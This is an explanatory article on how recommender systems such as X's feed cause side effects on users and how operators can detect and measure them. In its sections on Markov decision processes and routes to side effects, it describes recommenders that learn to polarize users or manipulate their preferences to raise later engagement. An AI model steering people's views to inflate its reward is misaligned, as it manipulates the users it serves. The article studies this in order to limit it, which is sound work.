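# Side effects of recommender systems on users: how to detect, measure and limit them

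## How a recommender system works and what counts as a side effect

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Netflix uses one to suggest films, YouTube to line up videos, and social networks to fill their feeds. Operators normally tune these systems for engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, likes, viewing time and return visits. Spending hours a day with such a system may lead someone to sleep less, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, or change their opinions. Engineers rarely set out to cause these changes, and the quantity that the system maximizes usually doesn't include them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward, call such consequences side effects.

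### One feed request, step by step

No model can examine every available item in the fraction of a second before a feed loads, so engineers split the work into stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual ones: candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small subset, a heavier model ranks that subset, and a re-ranking step adjusts the order for diversity, fairness or revenue. The social network X is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. X (2026) described the sequence in the notes to its May release. Many of the numbers below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the larger August release.

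When a user opens the feed, the system loads the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared, and the list of accounts they follow. It then retrieves a few thousand candidate posts from several sources. One of the two main sources is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The other is a model that turns the user and every post into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose vectors best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

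These early steps get less attention than ranking, but in a staged system a later model cannot recover a candidate that an earlier one discarded. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) makes this point about lightweight preliminary ranking. Not all systems still have separate stages. *LazUnirec* (2026) presents a deployed system that handles retrieval and ranking in one model.

For each surviving candidate, X's ranking model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions. The May list had fifteen, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, following its author, pressing "not interested" and reporting it. By August JOPR counted about sixty predictions. Predicting several responses at once is common practice well beyond X, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025). The system then combines the predictions into one number:

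score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. To use invented probabilities, suppose the model gives a photograph of a friend's dog a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. A provocative political post has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report. Its score is 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0468, or about 0.123. The political post ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong.

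The weights also change, so any published figure describes only one point in time. In the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick put the weight on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, and the weight on a like at 0.708. The thread is a weaker source than the code itself.

The system then makes a few adjustments to the summed score. For instance, it multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, and that of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. It selects the top 50 posts, runs a last visibility check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, and displays 35 as a slate, the set of items shown to a user at one time. Outsiders cannot inspect all of this final stage. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X kept private the systems that use its Grok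 model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

The user's reactions then affect the system in two ways. The faster way needs no retraining. X's model takes in the last 128 posts that a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, so a user's replies today change the candidate posts for tomorrow. The slower way is retraining, which uses the logged behavior of all users as data for the next version of the model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the system's outputs shape the behavior that shapes its later outputs.

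This loop is one reason why reading a recommender's code does not reveal its effect on users. When Twitter, as X was then called, released its code in 2023, the ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned against concluding that these posts got two to four times the reach, because scores affect reach only through the interaction between users and the algorithm.

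### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

A standard way to reason about such loops is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice in which each choice affects the situation in which the next one takes place. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the version for media feeds. It has five parts:

- The states *S* describe what the system has recorded about the user, such as clicks per topic over the last hour, six hours and day.
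- The actions *A* are the items or slates it can show.
- The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that showing *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- The reward *R* is a number, typically built from clicks or likes.
- The discount factor *γ*, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy is the rule by which the system turns what it has recorded about a user into the next recommendation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

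*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward from the next slate, *r*₁ the reward from the one after it, and so on.

A simple example shows what the discount factor does. A user has either broad or partisan taste in news. The system can show a news digest or a partisan clip, and it receives a reward of 1 for each click.

| User's taste | Item shown | Chance of a click | Taste afterwards |
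|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Digest | 0.5 | Broad |
| Broad | Clip | 0.3 | Partisan |
| Partisan | Digest | 0.2 | Partisan |
| Partisan | Clip | 0.8 | Partisan |

For a user of broad taste, the digest is worth 0.5 and the clip 0.3. If *γ* is 0, every term after *r*₀ vanishes, so the system keeps showing the digest. Such a system is called myopic because it maximizes only the response to the next slate. If *γ* is 0.9, showing the digest forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Showing the clip forever is worth 0.3 for the first showing plus 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.2 for all later ones, or 7.5 in total. A long-horizon system, which maximizes the total over many slates, therefore gives up some clicks at first to make the user more likely to click later. In this example, the system's choice switches from the digest to the clip at *γ* = 0.4.

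X's published score is myopic in form, since each term concerns the response to a single post. Other platforms have reasons to look further ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which reinforcement learning produced more engagement than older methods, and report that Facebook had already begun using it.

The table simplifies by treating taste as something the system can observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to read the next article on federal politics. Recommendations can influence what people think and like, even though the recorded state doesn't include it.

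### From a broken vase to a feed

The best-known example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The reward has no term for the vase, which amounts to giving it a value of zero, so saving even a little time outweighs keeping it intact.

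In a recommender system, a click takes the place of the box and a night's sleep takes the place of the vase. If the reward counts only clicks, a video that gets even slightly more clicks but keeps the viewer up until three in the morning scores higher than one that does neither. X's formula also subtracts for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, but those terms capture displeasure that users express about a post. Someone who happily watches until three presses none of those buttons, and none of the fifteen predictions in X's May list concerns sleep, regret or a change of opinion.

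Designers could add a penalty for lost sleep, then one for each other harm they think of. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can list every such harm in advance, so they suggest penalizing change to the environment in general. They expect side effects to be bad on average because side effects disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

That argument applies less well to people. Tastes change with or without a recommender, and a listener who discovers jazz through one has little reason to object. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. A neutral definition is therefore more useful here. A side effect is a change in the user that the system causes but that its objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Whether to limit it is a separate question. A guardrail is a penalty, constraint, design rule or check that limits a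 side effect while the system pursues its main objective.

Recommenders were not an obvious concern for side-effects research at first. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only output recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential for harm compared with machines that control industrial processes. This is plausible for a single suggestion, which a person can ignore, but much less so for thousands of suggestions, each chosen in light of the reactions to the last. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) named recommender systems as an important direction for side-effects research and cautioned that effects, such as those on health or cognitive ability, may not be immediate.

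Their classification also helps to explain why these side effects are easy to miss. Designers tend to notice an effect that stops a system from finishing its task, but a change in someone's opinions doesn't stop them from clicking. The change also may not show up in the system's own data, as with Alice and Bob.

### Three routes to a side effect

The remedy depends on how the change comes about. In user tampering, a system changes a user's preferences or opinions to increase later engagement. The toy system with *γ* = 0.9 is an example. Its reward still has no term for partisan taste, so the change counts as a side effect, but it indirectly increases the reward through later clicks. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users early and then serve them matching content.

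Screening items one by one does little against tampering, since every clip may be acceptable on its own. The guardrail has to remove the gain from tampering, either by shortening the system's planning horizon or by applying a penalty larger than the reward that tampering brings in. However, a shorter horizon also prevents the system from planning for things that users want over time, such as a sequence of lessons that gets harder.

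A feedback loop can change users without any such gain. If the chance that a user of broad taste clicks on the clip in the table is raised from 0.3 to 0.55, the myopic system also shows the clip, because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the user's taste still turns partisan. Later clicks don't affect this choice because *γ* is already zero, so setting *γ* to zero can't prevent the change.

Missing data can also sustain a feedback loop. Luo and colleagues describe how a system that underestimates a user's interest in a subject rarely shows it, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The user's feed stays narrower than their interests, and the operator may lose engagement. If the user's interests then shrink to fit the feed, that is a side effect that benefits neither the user nor the operator.

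Guardrails for feedback loops have to act on the loop itself, for example by showing some items that the current estimates would leave out. X's code has such a mechanism, which can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed, though its purpose is to find an audience for new posts, not to protect readers. Operators also need to follow users long enough to see a slow drift, and to compare them with a baseline to measure the system's effect.

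In a simpler case, a single item harms the user directly. A gory video can distress a viewer the first time it appears, whether or not it changes their tastes or later clicks. A shorter horizon would not prevent this harm, and a penalty on preference changes would not capture it. Checking the item before it is shown helps, as with X's final visibility filter.

Such filters miss some bad posts and remove some harmless ones. According to JOPR, X applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the user follows, partly because a spam filter strict enough to catch most bad posts also removes harmless ones that the user has asked to see. A post can therefore reach the author's followers but be filtered out of other users' feeds. A filter that judges each post separately will also miss harm that comes only from seeing many posts of the same kind.

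Real cases will often mix these routes, and usage logs may not separate them. In both versions of the toy example, the logs show a user who saw partisan clips and came to click on them more. But with a 0.3 chance of a click, the system would not have shown the first clip if later clicks had counted for nothing. With a 0.55 chance, it would have shown the clip anyway, so an operator who shortened the system's horizon would have changed nothing for the user.

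## Deciding which effects on users to watch for

Usage logs rarely show why a user changed, so a designer has to decide in advance which changes to look for. Published lists are a starting point. *Towards Responsible Media Recommendation* (Elahi, Jannach and colleagues) lists filter bubbles, echo chambers, misinformation, popularity bias, discrimination and unfairness. Some of these mainly hurt people other than the user, such as female musicians whom a music service recommends less often than men. Four effects harm users themselves and have been studied enough to assess: use beyond what people want, worse mood or mental health, repeated exposure of vulnerable people to harmful material, and narrowing tastes. Designers should also watch for changes in political attitudes, since *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that algorithmic ranking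 moved users' opinions in a conservative direction.

### The recommender, the platform and prior taste

Suppose a teenager feels worse after an evening on a video app. The recommended videos may be to blame, but so may a cruel message from a classmate, or the teenager may have opened the app because of a bad day. A different ranking would help only if the videos were at fault. To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers have to give similar people the same app with a different feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* similarly defines algorithmic amplification as the extra reach that content gets compared with some neutral baseline.

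*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. Two million randomly chosen users received randomly drawn posts in place of their personalized feed, while six million others kept the usual ranking. Over a month, the random feed cut time on the platform by 35% and the number of "toxic" posts that users viewed by 27%. These were political posts that an automated classifier scored as abusive, and Kalra used them to track attacks on India's Muslim minority.

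The averages combine opposite effects on different users. Among the users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, those with the usual feed viewed 38 in a month, and those with the random feed viewed 49% fewer. Among the users who had seen the fewest, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13. The usual ranking had concentrated toxic posts on some users and shown fewer to others.

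Kalra concludes that people mostly acted on tastes they already had. Users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they saw one, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. However, a month may be too short for tastes to change.

The measured effects also depend on which feed the algorithm is compared with. A feed of random posts is a harsh baseline because it removes useful matches along with harmful ones. A chronological feed is a milder change. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, found that chronological feeds substantially reduced the time users spent on both platforms. They also reduced uncivil content on Facebook, but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms.

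### Use beyond what users intend

Personalized ranking makes people stay longer. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to find out whether people wanted to stay. They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

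The experiment followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. A tracking app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

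To test for self-control problems, the researchers offered a separately randomized group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override a limit on the spot. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they trusted themselves to stop.

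Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. The 22 minutes capture the direct effect of the limits, but using the apps more today also strengthens the habit of using them. The model predicts that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. That figure depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants were also volunteers, and the surveys guided them through choosing their limits. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population made the estimate larger.

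The 31% figure covers whole apps, including web browsers and private messages on Snapchat, so it cannot serve as an estimate of what recommenders do. The effect of self-control problems also varies greatly between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that they account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and included nobody under 18.

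Kalra's experiment shows that ranking increases the time users spend, and Allcott and colleagues show that some time on these apps is unwanted. It is still unknown how much of the unwanted time comes from ranking. An operator could find out by randomly assigning users to a ranked or unranked feed, asking them each week how long they intend to spend, and comparing the gap between intended and actual use in the two groups.

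That gap is a better warning sign than total minutes, since someone may have planned to watch two hours of video. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) note growing criticism of screen time as a measure of digital well-being. Another useful sign is that a user repeatedly overrides a limit they set themselves. Breaking a limit that someone else set is a weaker sign. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* describes experiments in which researchers told young adults to keep their social media use under 30 minutes a day. Of 346 people with follow-up data, only 10% managed it for even one week, but some of the others may never have wanted to use social media so little.

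### Mood and mental health

A feed could worsen people's moods by favoring upsetting posts that get reactions, by leading them to compare themselves with others, or by taking time from sleep. However, most experiments test the effect of spending less time on social media rather than the effect of how posts are ranked.

The effects tend to be small. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the paid group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain came from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The same economists report gains of 0.09 from four weeks without Facebook in an earlier trial and about 0.05 from five weeks without Facebook or Instagram in another.

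*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with young adults, with more than 870 participants in total, that found no gain. But in the fourth, which set a 60-minute limit, more than half of the participants didn't meet the target on any of the 21 days, according to ConsumerAffairs. The results are therefore strong evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't help much, but weak evidence about what would happen if they did cut down.

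Researchers disagree sharply about how to interpret such numbers. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch separate a "product safety" question, whether social media harms the young people who use it, from a "historical trends" question, whether its spread helped cause the rise in adolescent mental illness in the 2010s. They answer yes to both. They argue that reducing use lowers depression in trials, and that several trials that seemed to show no benefit do show one when you separate results that the original analyses combined.

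The psychologist Christopher Ferguson takes the opposite view. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026), he argues that time on social media has "basically zero" predictive value for young people's mental health after controlling for factors such as neuroticism and family environment.

Part of the dispute is about what a short trial can measure. *Why Small Experimental Effects of Social Media Use Are Compatible With Large Real-World Effects* argues that randomized trials estimate a different effect from the one in the historical claim. A student who gives up Instagram for three weeks while every friend stays on it is in a very different position from a student whose school never took it up. This argument makes the trials weaker evidence against large harm, without showing that the harm is large.

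Recent British trials come closer to the group-wide comparison. CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows* describes a month-long trial in 309 households, where teenagers had a 15-minute limit per app, an overnight curfew or no social media apps. All three groups reported better sleep and mood, and many participants felt cut off from friends. Every group was restricted in some way, so the trial cannot show how much sleep and mood would have improved anyway. A larger trial in Bradford randomizes groups of pupils within schools, so that friends face the limits together. According to Arab48's *تجربة بريطانية تختبر أثر تقليل التواصل الاجتماعي في قلق المراهقين* (2026), 4,000 pupils had joined by October, but there were no results yet.

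There is less evidence about ranking itself. The Decoder reports on an experiment in which a browser extension reordered participants' feeds. People who saw more posts hostile to political opponents reported more anger and sadness. Those who saw fewer spent less time on the platform, which suggests that an operator who tunes the system for viewing time would have some reason to keep the hostile posts. In the Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, the historian Rebecca Lemov recalls a 2014 experiment that altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and slightly shifted their mood, as judged by their behavior on the site. Both experiments support an effect on passing emotions, but an operator would have to follow people for much longer to detect depression.

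### Harmful material and vulnerable users

An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose that a feed full of self-harm videos worsens the mood of one user in 200 by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. Average mood falls by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for any of the trials above to detect.

When someone in distress lingers on a video about self-harm or extreme dieting, the system treats the viewing time as a sign of interest and recommends more such videos. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *First, do no harm* that a recommender built to predict clicks treats all engaging content as suitable, whatever state the viewer is in.

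But their evidence that this happens is weak. They simulated recommendations with a film dataset, used a language model to label films as harmful or therapeutic, and gave users invented levels of vulnerability. Harmful films made up 18% of the catalogue but only about 9% of an ordinary recommender's top ten, so the recommender showed fewer of them than random selection would have. The share was the same at every level of vulnerability because it had no information about those levels. The simulation tests their proposed remedy and cannot show that real feeds draw people in crisis towards dangerous material.

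In automated audits, researchers create accounts, have software watch certain videos, and record what the platform recommends next. The findings go out of date quickly. For example, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and got different results, including on how much watch time affects later recommendations.

Software that accepts every recommendation also behaves unlike most people. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, reports that blindly following recommendations led to more extreme content in audits, but that real users mostly reached such content by other routes, such as links on other websites. This is reassuring about the typical user, but less so about someone with an eating disorder, who may accept recommended weight-loss videos almost as reliably as the software does.

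A live test at Facebook offers firmer evidence about repeated exposure, though for milder material. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) identified users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this material, so the ranking had caused part of their exposure. Their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test did not address whether the videos had harmed anyone.

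Operators can look for warning signs by comparing what users watch with what they have asked not to see. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, a registered trial, does this by asking participants which topics they would rather exclude, such as weight loss, and then showing them a stream of short videos that they can skip. Long viewing times on excluded topics would mean that attention is a poor guide to what these people want. Operators can also track the share of sensitive material in each user's feed and look at the users with the highest shares instead of the average.

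### Narrowing

Kalimeris and colleagues wanted to know whether a recommender could turn a slight leaning into a strong one. Their model, like X's search for candidate posts, represents the user's tastes and each item as vectors. The system multiplies matching entries and adds them up to get a score *s*, which it converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. It then picks an item at random, but gives high scores better odds:

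chance of showing an item = e^(*βs*) / (sum of e^(*βs*) over all items)

The parameter *β* controls how random the choice is. With two videos scored 1 and 0, the system picks the higher-scoring one 62% of the time if *β* is 0.5 and 88% of the time if *β* is 2. As *β* grows without limit, the chance of picking the top item approaches 100%.

The user in the model also changes. People like items with positive scores a little more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores a little less. Kalimeris and colleagues call this drift and set its size as

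drift = *γ* × (room left to move) × 2.33*s*e^(−*s*²)

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The "room left" is the distance between the predicted chance and certainty, so a chance can never exceed 100% or fall below zero. For a video with a score of 0.7 and a user with *γ* = 0.5, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%.

Because the predicted score was too low, the system raises it. At the new score, the user again likes the video more than predicted, so the score rises again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only state in which preferences stay the same under this process is having none, and that any user who starts with some preference moves away from that state. The proof requires only that the items vary along every dimension of taste in the model.

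In simulations with invented items, films and songs, higher values of *β*, which make ranking less random, made recommendations concentrate faster on items that matched the user's initial taste. The proof holds for every positive *β*, so in this model extra randomness slows the process but doesn't stop it. Users who leaned towards problematic items saw a growing share of them, even when these made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Recommendations reached the problematic items through similar but acceptable ones.

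These results all depend on the drift assumption. The formula has no term for boredom, so in the model, exposure to something the user likes never makes them like it less. Real people can tire of a favorite song by overplaying it. The model shows what follows if exposure reinforces taste, but researchers still need to measure how often it does.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) also studied narrowing, by simulating two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. The simulations used eight recommenders, retrained every month, and varied how often users picked from the recommendations, from never to always. The paper measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person consumes every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 as a few items dominate.

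At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. On Amazon the differences were small and depended on the recommender. But in the same simulations, each user's consumption became steadily more concentrated from month to month at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in diversity illusory.

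"Illusory" is fair in that users don't keep the variety they started with, but it is too strong as a description of what the recommender caused. Consumption also narrowed among simulated users who never took a recommendation, and on Last.fm those who took them ended up with more variety than those who didn't. Some of the narrowing comes from the simulation's design, because when users choose without a recommendation, 40% of their options are items they have often chosen before. An operator who sees a user's habits narrow over a year cannot blame the recommender without a comparison group.

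The choice of measure matters too. Someone who plays three artists equally often has a Gini coefficient of 0 and so looks more diverse than someone who plays thirty but has a favorite. Individual variety can also rise while users converge on the same products. With one recommender on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total purchases across items rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance on them.

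A narrow feed also doesn't necessarily narrow a user's tastes or views. Emily Weinstein, who studies young people's digital lives, told the Harvard Gazette about a 17-year-old whose feed showed prom content at every refresh. The girl found it tiresome but didn't think it changed how she felt about prom. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge a growing body of research suggesting that recommenders have not isolated large parts of the audience in bubbles. To tell whether users' tastes have changed or only what the feed shows them, an operator can look at what they search for on their own, or give them a varied feed for a week and see what they choose.

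### Telling an unwanted change from ordinary learning

Even a real change in taste may be welcome. In the same Harvard Gazette article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says "I like recommendation algorithms!" He is grateful for a tip about a new book on behavioral economics, and just as happy not to see anything about hockey, Jell-O or Bach. Sunstein wants this kind of feed, though it would score badly on most measures of diversity.

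Platforms can benefit users greatly even when people overuse them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that individual platforms give users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. A guardrail that only drives people away could therefore harm them more than it helps.

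To tell addictive features from merely engaging ones, Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether users would reject the feature if they were choosing in advance. A person who happily lets autoplay run at midnight might, if asked at noon, prefer to have it off. This test works well for habits people already know but badly for discoveries, because nobody can ask in advance for a kind of music they have never heard. It may also fail for adolescents, who, as Allcott and colleagues note, may not have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

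Asking users afterwards has a different flaw, because the recommender may have caused them to approve of the change. The user in the earlier example who moved from broad to partisan taste may now sincerely prefer partisan clips. It therefore helps to ask both before and after. If people object to a change beforehand and regret it afterwards, the operator can treat it as harm. If they expected to be happy with it but regret it, they probably underestimated how hard the app would be to resist, as did Allcott and colleagues' control group, who repeatedly used apps more than they had predicted.

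It is hard to judge a change that a user would have objected to beforehand but approves of now. The user may have outgrown a prejudice, or the system may have manipulated their views. To tell which, the operator has to look at how the change came about. Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, for instance by exploiting their lack of information or their focus on the short term. A change looks more like learning if the user knew that the feed was promoting a subject, could easily see other things, and kept the new taste after the promotion stopped.

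Operators have good reason to limit repeated exposure to self-harm material on less evidence than they would require for other material, because the possible damage is severe and a person in crisis may be unable to deliberate.

A designer's starting list could look like this:

| Effect | Observable sign | Evidence that the recommender is a cause | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse | Use exceeds what the user intended; the user overrides their own limits | Strong that ranking adds time; unknown how much of that time is unwanted | A minority of heavy users; Allcott and colleagues studied only adults |
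| Worse mood | More anger or sadness after certain feeds | Moderate for passing emotions, from experiments that altered feeds | People whose feeds contain many hostile posts |
| Worse mental health | Lasting change in repeated surveys of symptoms or sleep | Weak; most trials change time spent, not ranking | Disputed; most concern is about adolescents |
| Repeated exposure to harmful material | A high share of sensitive items in one user's feed; long viewing of topics the user asked to exclude | Strong for hateful posts (Kalra) and borderline nudity (Kalimeris and colleagues); weak for self-harm and eating disorders | People already drawn to the material, especially in a crisis |
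| Narrowing of tastes | Fewer subjects in the user's own searches and in choices from a varied feed | Mixed; mostly simulations whose results depend on their assumptions | In the model, users who are easily influenced |

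## Measuring effects on people who use the system

An operator who notices that users sleep less or follow angrier accounts still has to find out how much of the change the recommender caused. Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't measure this. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A simple click count attributes that visit to the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders, but the true share is probably lower, possibly much lower.

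Nobody can observe what the same user would have done with a different feed, so researchers randomly assign each user to one of two feeds and compare the groups' average outcomes.

### Choosing the comparison feed

The choice of the second feed decides which question the experiment answers.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | What ranking adds to users' own choice of accounts | Earlier ranking may have influenced whom they follow |
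| Random posts | Personalization as a whole | Useful matches disappear along with harmful ones |
| Older version of the recommender | The latest changes to it | Any harm that both versions cause cancels out |
| No feed at all | The whole service | Users also lose messages and groups, and spend the time elsewhere |

A chronological feed is a good baseline on X because users can select it, so the experiment compares two options that people actually have. It works less well on Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* notes that Facebook's leaked internal documents never mention such a feed as a reasonable alternative, partly because the pool of posts there is only suitable for a ranked feed. A group with hundreds of posts a day could crowd out posts from a user's friends.

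An older version is usually the most practical comparison for an operator that wants to check an update. But it gives little information about the recommender's total effect. For example, if both versions keep people up equally late, the comparison will show no effect on sleep.

### Assigning users and choosing outcomes

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The groups can become different again if more people drop out of one than the other, or if the people who ignore their assigned feed differ from those who use it. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which is called an intention-to-treat comparison. This keeps the groups alike but makes the effect look smaller, because some people in each group used the other group's feed.

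Besides engagement, researchers should measure the outcomes that the operator is worried about, such as sleep, intended and actual use, or opinions on particular issues. They should ask about these before and after the experiment. They should also record what each feed shows and what users do in response, or it will be hard to explain any effect they detect.

Testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. With twenty unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an experimenter can expect one "significant" result on average even if the feed has no effect. Two common precautions are to publish the list of outcomes in advance and to combine related questions into a single index.

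### How many people, and for how long

Suppose an operator wants to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, close to the gain in well-being that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to use their phones less. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

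*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 15.68 / *d*²

For *d* = 0.1, the operator needs 1,568 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the requirement, to 6,272.

Real experiments need more participants than this. If 15% of each group uses the other group's feed, use of the ranked feed differs by only 70 percentage points between the groups (85% versus 15%). This shrinks the measured effect from 0.1 to 0.07 and raises the number of participants needed to 3,200 per group. If 22% of participants then drop out, the operator has to start with about 4,100 per group.

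Asking the same questions beforehand recovers much of this loss, because researchers can then subtract differences that already existed between people. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample size falls by 49%, to about 2,100.

These numbers apply to the average effect across all users. If an effect is limited to a group that makes up one in 200 users, such as people in a crisis, a random sample would need more than 300,000 people in each arm to include 1,568 from that group. It is much cheaper to recruit such users directly and randomize among them, with safeguards that match the risk.

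Slow changes, such as changes in taste, take longer experiments to detect, but longer experiments lose more participants, and the operator may change the algorithm partway through. Measuring repeatedly helps to separate a brief reaction to a new feed from an effect that grows over time. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes weekly surveys in a test of a less toxic feed. Surveying people again after they return to their normal feed would show whether the effect lasts.

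### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they already used. About 76% used the algorithmic "For you" feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and offered $2.50 for using that feed and returning for the final survey. In all, 4,965 people completed it.

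This design contains two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on and 626 stayed where they were. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched it off and 1,918 kept it. The final results were as follows:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
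| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
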